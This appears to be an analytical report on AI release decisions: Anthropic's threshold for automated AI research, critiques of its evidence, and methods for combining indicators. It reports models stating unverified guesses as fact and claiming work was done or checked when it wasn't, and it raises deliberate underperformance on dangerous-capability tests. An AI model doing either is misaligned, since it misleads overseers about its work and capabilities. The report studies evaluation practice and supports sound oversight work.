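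Anthropic argues that a fourfold gain in productivity doesn't double the pace of research, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and working faster doesn't speed up the computers. It estimates that overall progress had sped up by less than 2 times and that reaching 2 would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed.

Anthropic doesn't publish the calculation, but its figures allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, so that multiplying productivity by *u* multiplies progress by *u*ᵃ. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double progress, then 40ᵃ = 2, and *a* is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by about 1.3 times, well below the threshold.

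Redwood Research disputes both the premise and the conclusion of this argument. It is unclear what Anthropic's staff meant by "4 times". They might have meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, or only that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI. The second claim is much weaker, because people use AI for low-value tasks that they otherwise wouldn't do. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the figure in the stronger sense is about 1.55.

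It also thinks that a real fourfold speed-up would be far more dangerous than Anthropic suggests. In its model, the pace of AI research depends on the speed of labour *L* and the computing power for experiments *C*:

pace of research = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

With *C* unchanged, making labour 4 times as fast makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes around two-thirds of AI progress to research of this kind and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff wouldn't affect. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast, close to Anthropic's threshold. Doubling the overall pace would require labour to be a little over 5 times as fast, rather than 40 times.

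The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour at least somewhat plausible. At 0.7, a fourfold speed-up would more than double overall progress and cross the threshold. At 0.3, it would raise progress by only about a third, and a doubling would require labour about 21 times as fast, roughly half of what Anthropic's figures imply. Nobody has measured the exponent well enough to know which value is right.

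The criticism suggests that Anthropic had a smaller margin of safety than it claimed, and that it published a figure readers couldn't interpret. It doesn't show that Anthropic reached the wrong conclusion. If the true speed-up was 1.55 times, Redwood Research's formula puts the gain in overall progress at around 1.2 times. In September, METR told Anthropic that it also suspected the original reports of a fourfold gain were too high.

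### Outside tests and the deciding judgement

METR, Epoch AI and other outside partners tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic completed its assessment. One test used an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Mythos Preview's work would have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week.

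The problem suited AI unusually well because the model could quickly check whether an idea had worked. But the model had too little time to run many experiments, so Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound on its ability. The model also judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, which matches what the staff reported. This agreement is valuable, but a lower bound can't show that a model is below a threshold.

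None of these indicators settled the question. The tests no longer separated models, the surveys were small or ambiguous, and the trend suggested danger until Anthropic explained it. Anthropic reached its finding mainly because its staff had been using the model extensively in their own work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic describes this as a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observations of how research was going. By the date of the system card, the model had been in internal use for six weeks.

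The company calls the judgement informed but says that "it is inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model does so well on any task precise enough to serve as a formal test. It was also less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The threshold has two separate conditions, and daily use mostly provides evidence about one of them, whether the model could replace researchers. A model might instead accelerate progress through a few narrow but extremely useful skills. Anthropic considered that unlikely by default and expected to notice if it happened. That expectation is also a judgement about what people would see.

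Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require the company to hold back Mythos Preview. The company still withheld the model from general release, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. The most restrictive decision about the model therefore came from judgement, without a written threshold requiring it. This is a point in favour of discretion, which critics often treat as a way of letting models through.

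### The same finding through September 2026

Anthropic didn't repeat the full exercise for every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model, so the finding on Mythos Preview could also cover it. The next model that did advance beyond the most capable one was Claude Mythos 5, in June.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, reaches the same finding on the same two grounds: the model was not close to replacing the researchers, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of progress caused by AI. For evidence, Anthropic no longer surveyed staff on whether the model could replace an entry-level colleague, and instead counted the model's failures in 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as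 fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In one case, it declared a software release healthy after looking for only one kind of error and missing many others.

This is better evidence than the three examples in April, because the reader can see roughly how common each failure was. Anthropic also included four sessions of typical value, most of which went well. But Claude did the initial sorting, and the company gave no figures for how often its human engineers fail in the same ways.

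If the bend in the trend at Mythos Preview had been the start of a compounding acceleration, the next leading model, Mythos 5, should have been even further above the old trend line. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the index, about as far above the line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. This inference is reasonable but early, because the margin of error was around four points either way and Anthropic's staff had had access to Mythos Preview for less than four months, so much of its effect on later models might not have appeared yet.

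METR, an outside evaluator, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need harder tasks to put an upper limit on the model's ability by testing alone. Anthropic's own tests had saturated in the same way.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave less evidence of some kinds, with no examples of failed tasks and no outside testing in its discussion of AI research. The company did add a harder version of its model-training test, which starts from already optimised code. Opus 5 sped up this code by 14 times and Mythos 5 by 8 times. Both results exceeded the threshold, which was again 4 times, so the new version couldn't rule either model out. Anthropic also added more useful evidence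 from staff behaviour, reasoning that if Opus 5 were a large practical advance for research, employees would have adopted it faster than they had. Usage is harder to exaggerate than survey answers, although habit could also slow adoption of a better tool.

By September, Anthropic had stopped running the old research tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies instead on a new test, CoBench. The model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to work out the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks that any model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The panel therefore has a rule-out test with a stated cut-off again, now based on real work rather than invented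 exercises.

Anthropic still used its own impressions to interpret the result. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the test might be at fault, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tends to conduct shorter investigations. That may well be right, but it shows how a panel can let its own experience decide whether a score counts as firm evidence or an artefact.

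Anthropic shared more with METR this time, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR found that Mythos 5.1 did impressively in a contest to speed up model training but remained below expert level on two tasks that needed more open-ended reasoning. It again thought the model was unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

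| Indicator | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old research tests | Reported, not relied on | Reported for comparison | Reported for comparison | Not run |
| Survey on replacing staff | 18 people | None | None | None |
| Failed tasks | Three examples | Five examples and counts from 886 uses | None | Summary only |
| Composite index | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 | 161.3, no further acceleration | 162.1, no further acceleration | 162.0, no further acceleration |
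| Outside testing of AI research | METR, Epoch AI and others | METR | None reported | METR |
| CoBench | Not used | Not used | Not used | Below 85% |
| Daily use by staff | Most significant factor | Most significant factor | Most significant factor | Most significant factor |

The scores in the table come from different editions of the index, which Anthropic recalculates as it adds data. By September it had revised Mythos 5's score down to 159.5 and Opus 5's to 160.7. Those changes are well within the margin of error, but they are about as large as the gaps between the models.

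The set of published indicators changed over time, but the most important one stayed the same. Some of the others also became harder to see. The September card summarises the model's failures without quoting any, and Anthropic redacted many of its internal measures of acceleration from the public version of its August Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because it saw early signs of a possible acceleration.

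According to the June system card, Anthropic's internal measures include indicators of how much of its research uses AI assistance. It would be hard to tell even from a high share whether either condition of the threshold had been met. AI could help with most of the work without being able to replace the people who do the rest, and Redwood Research cautions that AI doing 90% of the work may be much less useful than staff working ten times as fast.

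### The argument for judgement

Anthropic's experience suggests an argument for using a judged panel. Suppose no single test tracks the risk closely enough to decide a release, and people who use a model every day know things about it that tests miss and will candidly report them. Then a decision that draws on their judgement should be better than one that follows a score.

Anthropic's old tests are good evidence that a single test isn't enough. A company that had used the forty-hour mark on the coding task as its threshold would have declared that Mythos Preview could automate research, while its own engineers were correcting facts the model had invented. But this is a reason to use more indicators, and a mechanical rule can use several. The rule could also cover saturated tests, for instance by requiring the company to treat the threshold as crossed until a harder test rules it out.

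Anthropic does something similar for known chemical and biological weapons, treating Mythos 5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds because it couldn't rule that out. For automated research, it resolves the uncertainty the other way. One likely reason is that the company already had safeguards against known weapons, so the cautious assumption was relatively easy to act on. Whether or not that justifies the difference, a saturated test doesn't by itself require anyone to fall back on judgement.

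There is also decent evidence that people who use a model closely notice things that tests miss. Anthropic's staff complained about the model's research judgement, and METR later found that it performed weakly on the tasks that required the most judgement. But the same users were unreliable in other ways. The discoveries they first reported as major proved smaller on inspection, and their estimate of a fourfold productivity gain was probably too high. Anthropic calls such reports from internal users "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". Users also only know what the model does with the tools they have. Opus 4.6's speed-up on the coding task more than doubled when testers changed the software around it, which nobody could have learned from using the standard version. The Responsible Scaling Officer relied partly on what other employees said, so their mistaken impressions could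 affect the decision.

Candour is the hardest part of the argument for outsiders to test. To its credit, Anthropic has published much that it might have preferred to leave out, including the slope ratio, the employee who thought the model could already replace a colleague, and its own declining confidence. But it mostly checked the evidence that the model was highly capable. It investigated claims that the model had achieved something important, and it expected that talking to survey respondents would reduce the number who thought the model could replace a colleague. It reported no comparable effort to question people who said the model fell short, or to look for contributions that had gone unnoticed. Even if everyone involved was completely honest, this procedure would have tended to make the model look less capable than the first reports suggested.

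## Weighting several indicators

A company that measures several things about a model still has to make one decision about it. It might average the scores, act on the worst one, or let the people in charge weigh everything. Two companies with identical test results can reach opposite decisions because they combine the results differently.

### Two models and four rules

Suppose a company scores its models from 0 to 100 on four indicators of danger, where a higher score means more danger. Model A scores 90 on the first indicator and 20 on each of the others. Model B scores 45 on all four.

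The company could multiply each score *x* by a weight *w* and add up the results:

composite score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄

With equal weights, model A scores 37.5 and model B scores 45. A company that holds back any model scoring 40 or more would release A and hold back B. If it gives the first indicator a weight of 40% and the others 20% each, A's score rises to 48 while B's stays at 45, so it holds back both. Instead of averaging, the company could hold back any model that scores 80 or more on at least one indicator. It would then hold back A and release B.

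| Rule for holding a model back | Model A (90, 20, 20, 20) | Model B (45, 45, 45, 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 40, equal weights | Release (37.5) | Hold (45) |
| Average of at least 40, weights of 40, 20, 20 and 20% | Hold (48) | Hold (45) |
| Any score of at least 80 | Hold | Release |
| All scores at least 40 | Release | Hold |

The scores are the same in every row, so whoever picks the rule also picks which models the company releases, perhaps without realising it.

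In a weighted average, a good score can offset a bad one, and the weights determine by how much. With weights of 40, 20, 20 and 20%, it takes a 2-point improvement on one of the other indicators to offset each extra point of danger on the first. If any one score can trigger the rule, the others can't offset it, so A's three low scores don't affect the result. If all the scores must trigger it, a single low score clears the model, however high the others are.

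The right rule for combining indicators depends on what they measure. If four indicators all test hacking, and one scores 90 while the others score 20, the 90 may well be a mistake, perhaps because the answers had leaked, and averaging reduces its effect. If the four cover hacking, biology, chemistry and evading supervision, averaging makes little sense, because being bad at chemistry doesn't make a model that is excellent at hacking any less dangerous. Requiring every indicator to cross its threshold suits a risk where an attacker needs every ability, such as each step in making and releasing a pathogen, though the attacker may already have the skill that the model lacks.

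A geometric mean allows partial offsetting, but the company has to consider whether its scores measure danger or safety, because low values pull the mean down. A's danger scores have a geometric mean of only 29, below the cut-off of 40, so the company would release it. If the company instead subtracts each score from 100 to get a safety score, A has 10, 80, 80 and 80, with a geometric mean of about 48. That is below 60, the equivalent cut-off for safety, so the company would hold A back.

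### Fitted and equal weights

A developer can choose weights by recording the indicators and outcomes of past cases and using regression to find the weights that best predict those outcomes. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, warns that fitted weights generally need 15 or 20 cases per indicator before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. With four indicators, a developer would need 60 to 80 models with known outcomes.

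Fitting weights to several indicators requires a measurable outcome. AI developers lack a large set of models known to be unsafe, so they could fit the weights to something more common, such as the number of accounts they close for misuse. But those weights would mostly reflect everyday misuse and might be wrong for a rare attack that kills thousands.

The company can weight its indicators equally without any outcome data, as long as it knows which direction of each indicator means danger. Dawes found that equal weights work surprisingly well. He compared ways of setting weights in five sets of predictions, and the table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 would be perfect. For the random weights, he and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of weights per study and fixed only the direction of each indicator.

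| What the indicators predicted | Weights inferred from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
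| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Fitted weights clearly outperformed equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases and 11 indicators, or 78 cases per indicator. In the Illinois study, which had 90 students and 10 indicators, equal weights did slightly better. For the faculty ratings, the researchers fitted three weights on half of 111 students, or about 18 students per indicator. That ratio is within Dawes's range, yet equal weights still did clearly better.

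Moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the composites *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation is higher if *X* and *Y* tend to rise together. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because weights near the best ones give almost the same results. He concludes that the trick is to know which variables to look at and then how to add them.

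This is only partly reassuring for release decisions. Dawes was mostly concerned with ranking. When critics objected that a correlation doesn't reflect how serious different errors are, he replied that most social choices involve picking the best of several candidates, as when a university fills a fixed number of places. A developer instead decides whether one model is over a threshold, and the worst error may involve a model with an unusual profile, like A. Two sets of weights can disagree about that model even if they agree closely on almost every other one.

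Equal weights also require the company to put the indicators on a common scale first. Adding Mythos Preview's 399-fold coding speedup to the single yes in Anthropic's staff survey would give a total that depended almost entirely on the speedup. The usual remedy is to standardise each indicator by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This requires results from a reasonable number of earlier models. Putting every indicator on a 0 to 100 scale isn't enough, because if one runs from 10 to 90 across real models and another only from 45 to 55, the first will dominate an equally weighted average.

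Having more indicators doesn't always help. In one of Dawes's examples, fitted models used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 78% of the time, but the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time. Dawes chose that ratio from an already published study, so its small lead may be partly luck.

### Weights from experts and policymakers

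People can also choose the weights directly. Dawes describes how this worked in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets that would be more likely to stop someone from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets.

Hammond and Adelman separated the question of what mattered in a bullet from the question of how each bullet performed. The policymakers named three criteria: how well a bullet stops an attacker, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. Using these weights, they found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old one and was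 less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

This method needs ratings but no record of outcomes, which makes it practical for AI. It also gives each question to the people best placed to answer it. Security specialists know how well a model can hack, but they have no special authority to decide how many delayed products are worth one avoided attack.

However, the Denver weights were less equal than they looked. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical, since both depend on how deeply a bullet penetrates. Weighting the three measures equally therefore gave about two-thirds of the weight to penetration and one-third to stopping power. Perhaps the council would have wanted that, but nobody seems to have chosen it. The same thing happens if a developer gives equal weight to three similar coding tests and one biology test.

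The standard guide to such problems is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, mainly for people who build indexes that compare countries. When the OECD followed the handbook to build its own composite indexes, it started with an agreed concept of what to measure, chose relevant variables, and consulted expert groups on the variables and weights. It then ran statistical checks on the results.

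The handbook recommends sensitivity analysis, in which the builder changes one reasonable choice at a time, such as a weight, the way of combining scores or the set of indicators, and sees how much the result changes. B scores 45 under any set of weights, but A, which scores 37.5 under equal weights, reaches the cut-off of 40 if the first indicator's weight rises from 25% to about 29% and the other three share the rest equally. Leaving out any one of A's low scores also puts it above the cut-off, with an average of 43. A company that released A because it scored 37.5 would be relying on a choice that it could easily have made differently.

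A sensitivity check shows the company which decisions depend on the weights, but not which weights are right. Decisions that depend on the weights need a better argument than an average.

### How item response theory sets weights

The composite index that Anthropic used for its slope ratio comes from item response theory, a more elaborate method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. AI researchers have a similar problem because old benchmarks saturate and researchers often test new models only on the new ones.

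Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index that Anthropic adapted. They assume that each model has a single capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which indicates how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

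When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its predicted score is 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 1 scores 50%, one with a capability of 2 scores 88%, and one with a capability of 3 scores 98%. Raising capability from 1 to 2 adds 38 points, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 10 because the model already answers most of the questions correctly.

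Nobody observes *C*, *D* or *α* directly, so a computer starts with rough guesses and adjusts them together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. That was enough because a model tested on both an old and a new benchmark can link models tested on only one of them. They dropped models with three or fewer scores because these were too weakly linked to the rest.

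The resulting numbers have no natural units. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would fit the data equally well, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) observes that the index can combine so many benchmarks because its scale isn't tied to any outside measure, but that this also makes it harder to interpret. A developer using the index as a threshold would still have to work out what harm a model with a score of 165 could do.

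The method takes its weights from the curve, so it needs no record of harm and no expert to assign them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. Under the formula, a small gain in capability changes the score a lot near 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%. In the simple version that Ho and colleagues fitted, if two benchmarks have the same slope, an extra percentage point on one where the model scores 50% moves its estimated capability about five times as far as an extra point on one where it scores 95%. A saturated test therefore loses most of its influence without anyone removing it.

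Good scores can still offset bad ones because the method combines all scores into one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that tests identifying where a picture was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses this kind of problem by estimating four skills per model instead of one. A developer could also keep the single index and compare predicted scores with actual ones. This would reveal a model with mediocre overall capability but an outstanding result in virology, which the index alone would hide.

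### The choice of benchmarks as a hidden weighting

Whoever chooses the benchmarks influences the weights, even though no one assigns them directly, so the calculation is less neutral than it may look. Ho and colleagues give the example of splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty. This has almost the same effect on the fit as doubling the original's weight, although no model has answered a new question. A field with ten popular benchmarks will therefore influence the index far more than a field with one, even if the second field is more dangerous.

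The benchmarks cover what researchers have found interesting and convenient to test. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the index covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. None of these is a category of danger, so a model could become much better at helping someone grow a pathogen without its score changing noticeably.

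Epoch AI acknowledged the problem in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, where it said it planned to let users pick their own benchmarks "in case you disagree with our choices". Its *Domain-specific ECI* now gives separate scores for fields such as software engineering and mathematics. These scores keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate a model's capability only from benchmarks in that field. The cyber version also adds security benchmarks that the general index leaves out. A domain score is probably more useful for a release decision than the general one, because it measures capabilities more closely related to the risk.

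Ho and colleagues tested how much the selection of benchmarks matters by refitting the index 100 times, leaving out a random share of the benchmarks each time. In the full data, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale. In the refits, the median was 0.54 and the middle 95% of results ran from 0.43 to 0.64. The upward trend is clearly not an accident of selection. However, the top of that range is about one and a half times the bottom, a large difference for a company that wants to know whether progress has doubled.

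In another reassuring check, *Frontier Lag* replaced the Epoch index with one from the firm Artificial Analysis. Two of its main effects kept the same direction, although the second index could be calculated for only 55% of the papers. But if nearly all public benchmarks leave out a danger, every version of the index will leave it out too, and neither random omissions nor rival indexes will reveal the gap.

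Like any other indicator, a composite index gives false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested whether comparing slopes could detect a sudden acceleration, using invented data so that they knew whether one had occurred. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag cases for investigation alongside other evidence, much as Anthropic did with its slope ratio.

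### Any one trips, or all must trip

A rule can combine several tests without averaging them, for example by flagging a model if any one test does. Suppose a company has five tests for the same danger. Each flags 5% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. A model passes only if none of the five tests flags it, so the rule flags 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, of safe models and 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, of dangerous ones.

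If all five indicators must trip, the false alarm rate falls to about one in three million, but the company detects only 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, of dangerous models. It could also require some number between one and five to trip.

| Tests that must trip | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.97% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 94.2% |
| All 5 | Almost 0% | 32.8% |

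When all five tests look for the same danger, requiring two to trip instead of one removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and lowers detection by less than one percentage point. The rule works much less well if each test covers a different field and the model is dangerous in just one. The test for that field will probably trip, but another test would also have to give a false alarm, so the company would hold the model back only about 15% of the time. If one tripped test were enough, the company would hold it back about 84% of the time.

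The other assumption is that the tests err independently, but real tests share causes of error. If the testers use poor supporting software, or the model deliberately underperforms, the model may do badly on all five tests at once. In the extreme case, the five tests always agree, so they work as one test, with 5% false alarms and 80% detection under every rule in the table. Correlated errors therefore reduce both false alarms and detection under the "any" rule, and increase both under the "all" rule. Only shared mistakes violate the assumption, since a dangerous model will naturally trip many tests even if their errors are independent.

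In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) used a simulation to measure how correlation between metrics affects test results. The three work at Spotify, which tests product changes on randomly chosen users. With five independent metrics that had not really improved, at least one seemed to improve 22.7% of the time. When the metrics had a correlation of 0.99, this fell to 6.3%. They also simulated five tests with 80% power, meaning each had an 80% chance of succeeding when it should. The same increase in correlation raised the chance that all five would succeed from 32.8% to 76.6%.

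A company that adds a fifth test much like its other four gains little protection. It would gain more from a test that could fail for different reasons, such as one run by an outside team with its own software, even if that test were somewhat less accurate.

### Spotify's rule for releasing a change

Schultzberg and colleagues also describe a complete mechanical rule for release decisions. Spotify sorts its metrics by purpose. For a change meant to increase music listening, minutes of music would be a success metric. Minutes of podcasts might be a guardrail metric, since the company doesn't want to gain one at the expense of the other. Spotify also watches for deterioration in measures such as the share of users whose app crashes, and it tests the quality of the experiment itself, for instance by checking that the two groups of users are the planned size.

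The recommendation is to release the change only if at least one success metric clearly improves, every guardrail holds, no metric gets significantly worse and no quality test fails. A gain in a success metric therefore can't offset a broken guardrail.

The difference between a guardrail and a deterioration test matters especially for AI. A deterioration test looks for evidence of harm, so a small, uninformative experiment will usually pass it. The same experiment will usually fail a guardrail, which requires evidence that any harm is smaller than a margin set beforehand. Rule-out tests for dangerous abilities work like guardrails, because the developer has to show that the ability is missing. As a counterpart to the quality tests, a developer could refuse to count a result if the test had saturated or the model had cheated.

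Adding guardrails quickly reduces the chance that a good change is approved, though it never makes a harmful change more likely to pass. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, all ten will clear it less than 11% of the time. In a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the full rule without correction approved only about a quarter of the good changes.

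Their solution is to keep the standard and make each test more precise. A company with five guardrails that wants to miss at most 20% of good changes has to split that 20% into six equal shares, one for each guardrail and one for the success metrics together. Each test can miss only about 3%. The full rule needs a slightly stricter design, which raised the approval rate to 86% in simulations. Success metrics need a different correction because they offer several chances to find an improvement by luck. With five of them, each must have a false alarm rate of at most 1% to keep the total within 5%.

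Schultzberg and colleagues considered combining all the metrics into one weighted metric instead. They thought designing a good one would take long research and broad agreement inside the company, and that experimenters would struggle to understand the results. They also decided against more efficient statistical corrections because simpler ones were easier to explain.

The rule's logic applies to AI, but its error rates don't. Spotify can make a test more precise by enrolling more users, and because it assigns them at random, it can calculate the error rates fairly easily. An AI developer can add tasks to a test, but it can't find out how often the test misses a dangerous model. Spotify can also withdraw a change that annoys its listeners, while a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A developer that copied the rule should therefore tolerate many more unnecessary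 delays than a music service would.

### Weights that nobody writes down

The people who judge a panel of indicators also give some more influence than others, whether or not they think of it as weighting. They need no data beyond the indicators themselves, and they can consider evidence that the designers of a formula did not foresee. Whether a good score can offset a bad one depends on the judge and perhaps on the day. Anthropic named daily use by staff as the most significant factor in its findings on automated research, but nobody outside the company can tell how alarming the other indicators would have had to be to outweigh the staff's impressions.

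Unwritten weights can also undermine a written rule. Schultzberg and colleagues report that, in their experience, people always use information from outside the experiment in product decisions. Some experimenters leave a metric out of the rule because testing it properly would take too many users, and then look at it anyway. The metric then affects the decision, but nobody has accounted for its errors.

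Researchers can recover some of these weights through bootstrapping, a technique Dawes describes. They ask an expert to judge many cases, then fit a formula that predicts the expert's judgments from the indicators. The formula's weights approximate the expert's policy, even if the expert never consciously calculated anything. In the studies of student grades, the judges predicted each student's average from ten measures. Weights inferred from their predictions did no better than random weights with the right signs, which suggests that the judges knew which measures pointed to success but had little useful idea of how much each mattered.

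AI companies have made too few comparable release decisions to fit weights to their records, but they could use invented cases. With five indicators, Dawes's ratio suggests asking the responsible executive to decide on 75 to 100 imaginary models, including some with lopsided profiles like model A's. An executive who would hold back any model with a score above 80 has a veto. No set of weights can represent a veto, so a fitted formula would wrongly show it as a strong preference. People may also be stricter about an imaginary model than about a real one that their company wants to sell, so the answers would be most useful as a dated record to compare with the executive's later decisions.

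## Accuracy of fixed rules and of judgement

AI developers have made too few release decisions to show whether fixed thresholds or judged panels are more accurate. Psychologists, hospitals and economists have longer records, with outcomes they can check. Most of the psychological research compares formulas with people at combining a given set of indicators. Research on hospital patients is more relevant to whether one indicator can replace several.

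### Clinicians against formulas

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as the crime, age and number of previous offences, and used the number that experts considered favourable as a score. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the score at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe that this was the earliest comparison of a fixed rule with expert judgement.

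Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies comparing predictions made by formulas with predictions made by people in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" here means that a person, not necessarily a clinician, combines the information in their head. The formula did at least as well as the people in every study but one, and a later critic showed that the exception was a tie.

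William Grove then assembled a much larger collection of 136 studies, with 617 comparisons between formulas and human judges. The studies covered medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violations, the bankruptcy of firms and much else, and the judges ranged from novices to medical specialists. Grove put the results on a common scale and took the median difference within each study. He counted one side as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000, using a slightly different measure of the gap, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

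In most of the studies, the judges had all the information the formula used and more. The formula never had more information than the judges. Experience and professional training made little difference to how the judges compared with the formula. The eight studies in which the judges were more accurate had nothing obvious in common, which disappointed Grove, who had hoped to find fields where judgement works better.

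Still, formulas and judgement were about equally accurate in nearly half of the studies. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count in favour of the formula because it is usually cheaper. That makes sense for a parole board with thousands of cases, but a company that releases a few major models a year saves almost nothing by replacing its panel with a formula.

Grove also excluded comparisons in which the judges could decline to predict the hardest cases, because this would have made them look more accurate. The exclusion was fair, but it means that the results don't reflect how useful it is to be able to hold off on a hard case. A clinician in one of these studies generally had to give an answer, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can respond to a doubtful result by asking for a deep dive.

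The formulas in the collection ranged from a single predictor with a fixed, sometimes arbitrary cut-off to elaborate statistical models. Weighted formulas did best, and simple sums of raw scores did less well. The score of 64 to 8 therefore mostly supports mechanical rules that use several indicators, and is weak evidence for fixed thresholds in particular.

Those indicators can be human judgements. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, the researcher built a scale from 30 ratings of each patient. Some were fairly objective, such as how long the illness had lasted, while others were highly interpretive, such as those of the patient's character. She also chose the weights by judgement, based on earlier studies. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who didn't improve. The hospital's psychiatrists identified 52% and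 49%, even though the way the staff assessed outcomes probably favoured the psychiatrists. Clinicians' impressions were evidently useful, but the scale combined them into more accurate predictions than the psychiatrists made.

### Hiring and admissions

Hiring someone resembles a release decision in some ways. The employer has test scores, interviews and reports from people who know the candidate, and managers usually prefer to discuss this evidence and form an overall view. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) compared that approach with formulas in 25 samples from 17 studies. They matched the information available to the judges and the formulas as closely as they could, and never let a formula use anything that the judges lacked.

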